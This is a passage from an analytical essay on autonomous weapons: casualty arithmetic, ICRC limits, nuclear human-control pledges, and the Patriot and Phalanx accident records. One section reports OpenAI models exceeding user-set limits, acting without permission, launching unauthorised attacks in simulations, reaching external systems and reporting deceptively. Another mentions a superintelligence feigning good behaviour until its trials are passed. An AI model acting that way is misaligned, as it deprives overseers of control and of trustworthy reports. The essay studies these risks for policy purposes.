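Bogosian's best answer is a calculation. Suppose a war kills 100 people, 50 of them civilians. If both sides replace all their soldiers with machines and nothing else changes, the same war kills only the 50 civilians. Total deaths then rise only if wars become more than twice as frequent.

If civilians make up a share *c* of war deaths, each automated war kills *c* times as many people as before. Total deaths then rise only if wars become more than 1/*c* times as frequent. At a civilian share of 75 percent, the threshold is 1.33 times, or a third more wars.

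Bogosian takes 50 percent as his main estimate, following a historical study of wars over several centuries. The figures he collected for recent wars vary enormously:

| War | Civilian share of deaths | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | About 300 times |
| Gulf War, 1991 (direct deaths) | 8–17% | 5.9 to 12.5 times |
| Donbas, before 2022 | 25% | 4 times |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 40% | 2.5 times |
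| Lebanon, 1982 | 50–80% | 1.25 to 2 times |
| Kosovo | 73–84% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

The answer is strong for wars fought mostly between armies. It's hard to believe that governments would fight four times as many wars like the one in Donbas merely because their soldiers were safer. The answer is weaker for wars like the one in Kosovo, which would need to become only 20 to 40 percent more frequent.

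The formula can be used to work out how large an increase in the frequency of wars would matter, but it doesn't predict whether wars will become more frequent or by how much. In his earlier post, Bogosian again assumed a civilian share of 50 percent and found that robots would increase total casualties only if governments valued the saving from losing machines instead of soldiers at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought robots could raise or lower casualties, and that they were more likely to help in wars of national security and more likely to do harm in foreign interventions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't measure the effect either.

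### Where the calculation breaks down

#### Only one side has the machines

The threshold assumes that both armies automate, but the invasions that most worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues involve very unequal opponents. Bogosian puts deaths in the whole Iraq War at 4,800 among coalition forces, 35,000 among Iraqi combatants and 100,000 among civilians. If both sides had fought with machines alone, 100,000 people would have died instead of 139,800, and a 40 percent increase in the frequency of such wars would have cancelled the gain. If only the coalition had automated, 135,000 people would still have died, and an increase of only 3.6 percent would have cancelled the gain.

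The most serious weakness in his answer is that the country that automates first gets nearly all the political relief, while most of the people who die are on the other side.

#### Each war kills as many civilians as before

If automation multiplies the civilian deaths in each war by *k*, the threshold becomes 1/(*ck*). With a civilian share of 50 percent, the threshold starts at 2. It would rise to 2.5 if more precise weapons killed a fifth fewer civilians, and fall to 1.5 if a defender's turn to terrorism raised civilian deaths by a third.

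Recent evidence doesn't settle which is more likely. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Only some of those drones were even semi-autonomous, and nobody knows how many civilians artillery or infantry would have killed instead. Still, the figures don't support the idea that civilians become safer as machines do more of the fighting.

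Wars could also last longer, because a government that is losing only equipment has less reason to make peace than one whose soldiers are dying. A war that lasted twice as long could kill as many civilians as two wars, although it would count as one in the formula.

Bogosian notes that indirect deaths from disease and the collapse of public health after the Gulf War may have brought civilian deaths to several hundred thousand. If the total was 300,000, the civilian share was above 70 percent and the threshold was about 1.4, far below the figure in the table. But he argues that the alternatives to war, such as sanctions and frozen conflicts, also cause indirect deaths.

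#### No war becomes nuclear

If civilians made up half of Bogosian's estimated 87,000 war deaths a year, complete automation would save 43,500 lives a year, provided that wars became no more frequent. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an added risk of one of about 1 in 2,300 a year would cancel that saving.

Bogosian adds that after a clash between machines, a government can pay compensation for the ones it destroyed. In its 2024 submission, the United States also expects such clashes to be easier to defuse, and says that automatic defences can give leaders time for a deliberate response. But Bogosian concedes part of Aguirre's point about rapid escalation, which he compares to the way automated trading can crash a stock market within minutes. Such a small probability can reverse the result of the casualty calculation that the calculation can't show automation is safe for nuclear-armed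 states.

### Beyond narrow systems

Bogosian's case is about machines that replace an infantryman or a gun crew. Ordinary safeguards work on such machines by exposing incompetence. For example, if a weapon fails to recognise a uniform in a test, the army sends it back. The danger that Vold and Harris describe comes instead from a system's goals. A superintelligence would easily pass the uniform test, but its skill would not show whether it would keep serving its owners' aims.

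Bogosian considered whether a hostile AI might take over autonomous weapons. Like some of Pfeifer's critics, he thought a superintelligence wouldn't need them to gain power. He also expected a weapon able to reason as well as a soldier to be suspicious of strange or unlawful orders. But a machine that can reject a hacker's order because it judges the order illegitimate can reject its commander's order for the same reason, which could make it harder to control.

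He also did not think ordinary safeguards were enough against a country's own leaders. He thought critics worried too much about accidents and neglected who would command these weapons in a domestic power struggle, and he favoured a rule that the weapons must always refuse to target their own country's people.

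## The view that only certain uses must be ruled out

Bogosian's rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's people limits what the weapons may do, but not how intelligent they may become. Supporters of a middle view want more limits of this kind. They expect military AI to keep improving and want governments to rule out the most harmful uses, but they disagree about which uses those are. Humanitarian organisations worry mainly about who gets killed on the battlefield, while some strategic analysts worry more about AI setting off a war between great powers.

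### One judgement for every possible strike

The most detailed humanitarian proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of armed conflict. Under its two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases the limits on what a commander can know.

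A soldier firing a rifle can judge whether the shot is lawful just before taking it. Someone using an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before activating it, for every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Nobody could do this for a weapon with few constraints, because there are too many possibilities to consider. Each of the ICRC's limits removes some of these possibilities.

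### Weapons to prohibit

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using one to firing blind. The Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, would probably meet this standard, because its users can say what will trigger it. A weapon that kept learning after launch would not, since it might attack things it had never attacked in tests. The ICRC has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose behaviour commanders could predict only as a set of probabilities.

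It isn't clear how much this would prohibit. The ICRC's main objection is to software that changes during an attack, and an army could meet that objection by freezing the software before launch. But its recommendations also list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, and nearly all modern image recognition uses machine learning. Read that way, the prohibition would cover most AI weapons that choose their own targets. The humanitarian version limits some kinds of capability, because an army could not use a more capable weapon if nobody could explain what it would do.

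The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, a general description such as a shape or a heat pattern. Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds, and often depends on things that no profile captures. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses legal protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons.

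A drone that searches for human figures would fail this test, but a weapon that recognises tanks would pass because its target is the vehicle rather than the people inside. Most states drew the same line for mines in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. This distinction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a tank crew may also want to surrender.

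### Limits on the rest

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under several restrictions. In the table, the submarine and truck examples come from the ICRC, and the others show how its tests would apply to familiar kinds of weapon.

| Limit | Reason | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | They are unlikely to become civilian before the strike | A weapon triggered by the sonar signature of an enemy submarine | A weapon that attacks utility trucks because soldiers use them, when fleeing civilians drive similar ones |
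| Places without civilians | Users can't judge in advance who will be near an unknown target | Phalanx, firing at missiles over open sea | A drone hunting armoured vehicles in a city |
| Short duration and small area | Circumstances change, and the original judgement goes out of date | A munition that searches one stretch of front for an hour | An anti-vehicle mine that stays live for years |
| Few strikes | The user has to judge every one beforehand | A munition that can destroy one radar | A swarm told to destroy every tank it finds |
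| Human supervision | Someone must be able to call off an attack that has become unlawful | Patriot, with a crew watching | A drone with no radio link and no way to disarm itself |

Supervision isn't always feasible, and a weapon without it would need a reliable way to destroy or disarm itself. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a precedent, since it exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to attack a single object and can both destroy and deactivate itself.

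The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia shows why the restrictions are needed as well as the prohibitions. It was probably aiming at propane tanks, so the rule against targeting people might not have covered it. But a petrol station is not military by nature, the drone was flying in a city, and nobody could call it off.

Most armed forces already stay close to these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC wants to make this practice binding before armies abandon it. It points out that states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 before the weapons were used on the battlefield, which made compliance easier. But armies already relied on anti-personnel mines, and some military powers still refuse to give them up before their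 potential enemies do.

By that reasoning, the best moment for a treaty may be passing, because Ukraine and Russia are both adding autonomy to weapons they use every day. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to two more years of work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Anews reports that the ICRC called this a missed opportunity.

The ICRC agrees with the US government that existing law already constrains these weapons, and says that a rigorous legal review should lead a state to many of the same limits. But they disagree about whether existing law is enough. States interpret the law differently, and the ICRC wants a treaty to give them one agreed interpretation.

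### Ruhl's case for starting with the great powers

Christian Ruhl set out the strategic version in a study for donors, also published as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022). According to the Founders Pledge summary, autonomous weapons could worsen other dangers in several ways. They could speed up decisions in a crisis and make military systems complex enough to cause accidents. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, could make errors harder to catch. Military competition could also weaken efforts to make advanced AI safe.

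The worst outcomes would be a war between great powers or a nuclear war, which could kill millions or billions of people. Like Aguirre, Ruhl therefore thinks that most of the expected harm comes from a few very large wars. He advises donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including nuclear stability, and on the states most likely to build and use these systems, perhaps beginning with talks between two countries.

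Ruhl recommends research and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of tests or agreed procedures for when forces meet, over a binding ban. These measures reduce misunderstandings without requiring anyone to give up a weapon, so rivals may accept them when they would reject a treaty. His scope is also broader than the ICRC's because it includes early-warning and decision-support systems.

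His argument is partly about where more money would do the most good. Large organisations were already campaigning for a ban, while few people studied the strategic risks. This doesn't show that a ban would be useless. The neglect he described has also eased. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says policymakers have given more attention to military AI in general since 2023. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, says a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026 was the first under UN auspices on what military AI means for international peace and security.

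His main point is still strong, because the humanitarian limits are loosest where a great-power war might begin. The ICRC's example of an acceptable weapon is one that recognises enemy submarines, but some submarines carry the nuclear missiles a country would use to retaliate. A weapon that could reliably find and sink those submarines might make a nuclear crisis far more dangerous even if it never hit a civilian ship. Two fleets of autonomous warships could also start a war in mid-ocean while obeying every ICRC limit.

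The strategic version has the opposite gap, since a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not protect civilians from drone attacks in Sudan. It also depends on rivals wanting to cooperate. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, but that neither country was prepared to slow its pursuit of the lead.

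### Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

The clearest example of a use governments say they have ruled out is letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France have a broader policy, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

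The difference could matter if AI wrongly detects incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation, and a president with only a few minutes to respond approves it. The American-Chinese pledge would have been kept, because a person made the decision. The British and French wording also requires people to be involved in producing the warning, where they might have caught the error.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites both statements and goes further. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

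Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Countries that voted against the resolution didn't necessarily oppose human control, since the text approvingly cites pledges by three of them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international rules on AI. The US delegation had objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

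These commitments are weak. The 2024 affirmation is a political statement, and one of the two presidents who made it has left office. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and this one provides only for voluntary reporting "without prejudice to national security". Mennesson and Harjani still see the resolution as a platform for discussing what role people should have in nuclear command. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more doubtful, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

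Events since then support the doubts. The Assembly wanted treaty meetings to help develop common understandings. But Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus. In December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story.

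The pledges also leave "human control" undefined. None specifies how long a person must have to decide, or whether that person must see evidence that hasn't passed through the AI. They don't settle whether AI may recommend a launch, and they provide no way to check what a government has installed. Human approval can become a formality, as it reportedly did with Lavender in Gaza.

### Whether a line drawn by use can hold

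The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Kritski and Almeida discuss, warned decades ago that armed forces would inevitably adapt civilian advances in AI. His warning also applies to software first used in ways the ICRC's limits allow. The ICRC's analysis leaves out weapons that only lock onto a target chosen by a person, as most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones do. But software that can recognise a tank for a pilot can also select one as a target without a pilot. The Hornet already makes the distinction between these two uses less clear.

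The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also harder to see in software than in a mine. A footstep is normally much too light to set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a drone with a camera might need only a different recognition model to target people instead of vehicles. The ICRC partly deals with this by covering weapons "designed or used" to target people, so using an anti-tank drone against infantry would break the rule whatever its makers intended.

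Rules about use can work even when the same weapon can be used lawfully or unlawfully. A rifle can shoot a soldier or a prisoner, and the law against shooting prisoners still matters. Investigators can sometimes establish afterwards what a machine was doing, as the specialists who read the code of the Zaporizhzhia drone did. It is much harder to show an enemy beforehand that a drone will operate only in permitted ways. Rules about use are therefore better suited to judging attacks than to stopping an arms race, because governments want assurance about their rivals before they give up an advantage.

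Decision-support systems leave a bigger gap. A state could take software that selects targets and add an officer who approves each one with a click. Under the ICRC's definition, the system would no longer be an autonomous weapon, and none of the limits would apply. The ICRC has addressed these systems in a separate submission to the UN, but the two-tier approach gives states a reason to choose nominal human approval over autonomy they would have to restrict.

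### Whether it covers superintelligence

The ICRC's rules would probably prohibit one kind of superintelligent weapon, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. The rules require users to anticipate what a weapon could strike, and an AI far more intelligent than its users would often act in ways they couldn't foresee. Its users might confidently predict that it would win a battle, much as people can predict that a chess program will beat them without knowing its moves, but that wouldn't meet the requirement.

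The same rules don't cover advice, so they would allow a superintelligence to advise a general. They also wouldn't stop it from inventing new weapons. The nuclear pledges have a similar weakness, because a president could keep the formal decision to launch while a superintelligence supplied the warning, the options and the most persuasive argument for one of them.

A more basic difficulty is that limits on use are instructions to people. They can work while commanders decide what a machine does, but a system that had escaped its operators' control would have no reason to obey a treaty between governments. Ruhl includes artificial general intelligence among the strategic risks, and confidence-building measures might ease the competition that leads developers to neglect safety. But they would not make a superintelligence controllable once it had been built.

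Kritski and Almeida set the problem aside, saying their concern is extreme harm from human use of AI and not "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". Yet they base their case on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that modern technology threatened the continuity of human life and that people should be guided by anticipating the worst. If that is a good reason to limit autonomous weapons before the evidence is complete, it seems to apply to superintelligence too.

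## Whether more capable weapons are easier or harder to control

Optimists and pessimists about AI weapons agree that early versions will make dangerous mistakes but disagree about what happens as the weapons improve. Bogosian expects machines to outperform people at more and more battlefield tasks and so cause fewer accidents, and he fears that rules written for crude weapons could delay much safer ones. Aguirre, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, thinks the weapons will remain dangerous after they stop being incompetent, because their competence will itself be a danger.

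These predictions concern different failures. A weapon can misread a situation, such as by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier, and better recognition makes this less likely. It can also read the situation correctly and do something its users didn't want, such as destroying a headquarters they had meant to spare during ceasefire talks. Greater capability doesn't remove that second risk and may increase it, because a more capable system can find more ways to carry out an order. A falling rate of misidentification would therefore support Bogosian's view of the first failure, but it wouldn't show whether the second was becoming more or less likely.

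Fewer errors per mission wouldn't guarantee fewer errors overall, either. If a weapon makes half as many errors per mission as its predecessor but its owners send it on ten times as many missions, it will make five times as many errors.

### Why an enemy makes predictability costly

Aguirre explains how competition could make capable weapons harder to control:

1. Commanders need to know when a weapon will act, against what and how. This is already difficult, because war can put the weapon in situations unlike its training data.
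2. The enemy builds weapons to fight it. If the enemy can also predict what the weapon will do, it can exploit that.
3. The makers therefore have a reason to replace clear rules with improvisation, which makes the weapon harder to beat but also harder for its own side to predict.
4. Both sides also compete to observe, decide and act faster than the other.
5. The opposing weapons end up reacting to each other in ways nobody foresaw, and too fast for people to intervene. An army that slowed its weapons down for the sake of supervision would put itself at a disadvantage.

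The Phalanx close-range naval gun shows how a clear rule can become a weakness. Its computer looks for contacts that are approaching the ship, could hit it and are flying within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. This lets the crew predict fairly well what the gun will shoot at, but an enemy who knew the settings could do the same and might attack with something slower than the minimum speed.

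Still, a weapon with unpredictable tactics can have predictable limits. A torpedo might zigzag at random but stay inside a fixed area and attack only one class of warship. Neither side could foresee its path, but its owners would know the worst it could do. An enemy could exploit those limits by staying outside the area, much as fighters already exploit rules against bombing hospitals, but armies often accept that disadvantage. Aguirre's mechanism is therefore better understood as a pressure than as a law. The pressure is greatest on the limits that most hamper a weapon in battle. One of these is waiting for human approval, which takes time and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

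Testing can't fully relieve the pressure, because each side keeps its best weapons secret, so neither can try its own against the other's before a war. Aguirre adds that the effects of many interacting systems can be even harder to predict than the behaviour of one.

He also doubts Bogosian's expectation that effectiveness and lawful behaviour will improve together. If killing enemies is a much simpler technical problem than obeying the laws of war, weapons could become effective enough to win a war long before an army could trust them to obey those laws.

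### The Patriot losses of 2003

Some of the best-documented failures of an automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the US used Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and on 2 April it misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

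The error rate depends on whether we compare the losses with engagements or with sorties. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported that two of the 11 American engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which works out to one loss for every 20,500.

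Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile made nearly a fifth of the engagements wrong. If that chance had been ten times smaller, we would expect 0.2 wrong engagements alongside the nine right ones, or about 2 percent of the total. Better recognition would have helped a lot, as Bogosian's view implies.

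By the same arithmetic, a drone in a city would need very accurate recognition. Suppose civilians outnumber soldiers by 1,000 to one, and the drone recognises every soldier but mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a soldier. It would still select about as many civilians as soldiers.

Software was only part of the problem. The Register (2004) reported a British finding that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had failed, and that inexperienced American troops relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the US identification system had performed just as badly in many training exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, poorly linked to other radars. CNAS (2017), a defence think tank in Washington, blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures. People made a similar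 mistake without Patriot's software when a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system.

A rule requiring human approval for attacks on aircraft might not have prevented the losses. Zweibelson describes a defence system that fires on rockets immediately but leaves the decision to a person when it detects something as large as an aircraft. Such a rule depends on the system classifying its targets correctly. In Iraq the software had classified both aircraft as missiles, so the rule might never have applied.

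### Why the crews trusted the software

After the losses, an American general complained that Patriot crews showed "absolute trust in automation" and asked for a study of how this had happened. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. The team found that the problem had begun many years earlier.

Patriot's designers automated tasks without working out what this left for the crew to do, or whether people could do it. Trials had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include warnings about this. After Patriot's seeming success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its users came to value reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The crew that fired on the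 Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but Hawley reports that nobody had tested this.

His account supports Aguirre's conclusion, but for a reason unrelated to improvisation. Patriot became more automated over 25 years as threats grew more complex, and its operators gradually shifted to supervising it. The system got better at stopping missiles, while the people responsible for it became less able to catch its mistakes.

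A software upgrade meant to correct these problems did not do so immediately. In a later trial, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still far too common. The Army's own assessment concluded that operators needed more training to use the upgrade than the current standard provided. But Hawley says the crews arrived badly prepared, so the trial doesn't show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the training. The Army began to plan a command post where more people would see the whole air picture before anyone fired, and training that emphasised active thinking over drills.

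This is a case study of the automation bias that Ruhl warned about, but it can't show how common the bias is. Investigators studied these crews because something had gone wrong, and a crew that correctly overrules its software causes no accident to investigate. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give some crews recommendations containing planted errors, give others only the raw radar picture, and compare their decisions. They would also need to vary the software's reliability, because an operator who has seen 1,000 correct recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully than an operator who has seen ten. If so, making the software more reliable could make operators worse at catching its remaining errors.

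### The Phalanx record

Phalanx has been in service since 1980, long enough to build up a record of accidents, most of them during exercises.

| Year | Ship | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | USS *Antrim* | Debris from a target drone that the gun had hit bounced off the sea and struck the ship | 1 |
| 1989 | USS *El Paso* | The gun fired again at a drone that was already falling and hit another American ship | 1 |
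| 1991 | USS *Jarrett* | In automatic mode, the gun fired at decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri*, and four rounds hit the battleship | 0 |
| 1994 | *Cheng Kung* (Taiwan) | The gun shot down the aircraft that was towing its target | 4 |
| 1996 | *Yūgiri* (Japan) | The gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing its target | 0 |

Software able to distinguish an aircraft from a target drone, or wreckage from an incoming missile, might have prevented three of these five accidents.

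The Taiwanese investigation nevertheless blamed human errors. Although the ship faced no enemy, the captain had put the gun in automatic mode because he feared that his crew would otherwise fire too late. That setting weakened human control by bypassing important safety steps. He had also posted nobody on deck to confirm the aircraft's position. When the pilot answered a non-standard radio call with "OK, ready", the weapons officer took it as clearance to fire. The crew was not using the remote control panel, so the captain could not press its disengage button.

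Leaving an automatic weapon inactive can also lead to deaths. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was in standby mode because the crew did not expect an attack. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

Bogosian tried to compare the deaths that Phalanx has caused and prevented. He counted two people killed in accidents. He then looked at four American ships, including the *Stark*, that carried the gun and had suffered deadly attacks or collisions. Across the four ships, 71 of about 1,000 crew members died. Replacing their nine Phalanx guns with 18 less effective manual turrets would have required 36 more sailors, about 2.5 of whom would have died at the same rate. He concluded that Phalanx had probably reduced deaths overall.

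The difference is only half a life, and the comparison leaves out the four people killed in Taiwan. Including them would raise the death toll to six, although a fair count would then also need to include the sailors that foreign navies no longer needed aboard. Two of Bogosian's four cases were collisions with merchant ships and did not involve the gun. His calculation measures the benefit of having fewer people on a ship that gets into trouble, and is very weak evidence about how well those people control the gun.

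The accidents are consistent with both Bogosian's and Aguirre's views, because both expect simple weapons to make mistakes that better ones would avoid. Phalanx and Patriot contained no modern AI at the time and faced no enemy that was adapting its own AI to outwit them. Testing Aguirre's prediction requires evidence about much more capable systems.

### Whether general-purpose models stay within their orders

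GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to such a test, although it is not a weapon. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but decided not to in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools when this could be unsafe.

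The model was also less reliable in reporting what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Armed forces would face a similar choice. They would want a system that keeps going when the enemy jams a link or blocks a route, but such a system might also treat a restriction as an obstacle. If its reports were inaccurate, commanders might not learn that it had exceeded its orders. The automatic logs that the United States describes would help only if the system couldn't edit them.

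Other evidence suggests that the same upgrade can make a model better at resisting malicious users but worse at staying within a legitimate user's orders. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released before the shelved version, is significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. That could make it harder for an enemy to turn a military's model against it. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack without authorisation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it was also more likely to do so than GPT-5.5.

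The problems have also occurred outside simulations. AI agents reached external systems during tests and training in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about one such incident for a week.

This evidence supports Aguirre more strongly than the accident records do, but it has serious limits. OpenAI ran the GPT-6.1 tests itself, and the press accounts give no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. A difference between two neighbouring versions could also result from a training mistake that the company can fix. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that documents made by the new model follow users' directions more closely, but this doesn't show whether the model asks before taking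 an unauthorised action.

A military system could also have much narrower permissions than a commercial assistant. Engineers might give it no internet access and put a physical lock between it and any weapon. The results for Astra show what a capable model may try to do, but the harm it could cause depends on what people connect it to.

### A test record that could settle the matter

A useful record would follow several generations of a weapon through the same tasks, and would report different failures separately:

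- how often the weapon misidentifies a target, with the number of people, vehicles or aircraft it observed
- how often it does something outside its orders, even when this helps the mission
- how well its operators predict its behaviour, using forecasts they write down before each trial
- how often operators catch planted errors, and whether they can stop an attack in time.

The trials would need an adaptive opponent that the weapon's makers had never seen. The results would strongly support Bogosian's view if every kind of failure became rarer with each generation, even against such an opponent. If misidentifications fell while unauthorised actions and failed predictions rose, Aguirre would be right about the systems tested.

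Showing that an error is rare takes very many trials. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, to show that a new system would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights, the Patriot rate in Iraq, testers would need about 61,500 flights in which it shot down none. Testers could simulate that many flights, but the simulations would have to include the failed signals, weak communication links and tired crews that cause real accidents.

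Outsiders would also need access to the results. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot study and kept the full report classified. Armies have good reasons to keep detailed results secret, since an enemy would learn from them how to defeat the weapon. Independent inspectors could examine the records and publish only the error rates, although even those might reveal a weakness.

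Even a perfect trial record would be less reassuring for a superintelligent weapon. Using tr
 statistics to predict how a system will behave in war means assuming it will behave as it did in the trials, but a system planning what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" would behave well until it had passed them.

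## Whether AI weapons make nuclear war more likely

Patriot's errors in 2003 killed three airmen but did not lead to retaliation, because the aircraft belonged to allies. A similar error between nuclear-armed rivals could lead to retaliation and eventually nuclear war. Aguirre's argument about global catastrophe and Ruhl's case for starting with the great powers both depend on this possibility.

### Six routes to nuclear use

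Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which military AI could make nuclear use more likely. Several involve nuclear command systems, meaning the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the communication links, and the people who make and carry out decisions.

| Route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software authorises a launch, or picks targets after a launch order, without people checking it |
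| Pressure on leaders | A faster conflict leaves leaders less time to find out what is happening |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in something that nuclear forces rely on, such as an electricity grid |
| False information | Fabricated or distorted reports mislead leaders |
| Cyberattack | Hackers using AI disrupt nuclear command systems, or seem to be trying to |
| A weaker deterrent | Better surveillance makes a first strike look feasible, or makes a rival fear one |

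A government might escalate intentionally because it thinks it can win by striking first. It might also escalate inadvertently, because it has wrong information or because a third party has tricked it and a rival into fighting. In an accidental escalation, failures by people and machines lead to nuclear use without anyone making a properly informed decision.

Automated launch is the most familiar fear, and it has a precedent. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic launch system with a few human operators. Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin.

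Few governments seem to want anything similar today. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. But there is a reason to automate, since survey experiments cited by Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence* suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it. An enemy might doubt that a president would order a pointless retaliation after losing a war, but would have less reason to doubt that an automated system would carry it out.

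On the other five routes, people still decide whether to launch, but they can decide disastrously. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018), a commentary from an American research organisation, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling a nuclear weapon.

### False warnings

In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles (World Economic Forum, 2018, *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*).

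AI could make such errors rarer by comparing data from more sensors. According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers thought that better analysis of an adversary's actions could reduce misinterpretation, and that AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But they feared that governments would come under pressure to use AI before it was ready.

The danger depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely people are to act on them. Suppose an old system raises one false alarm a year, and the chance that leaders respond to each with a launch is 1 in 10,000. A new system that raises one every ten years is safer only if the chance of a launch after each false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000. That chance could well rise, because people are less likely to doubt a system that is almost always right. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their software in a similar way.

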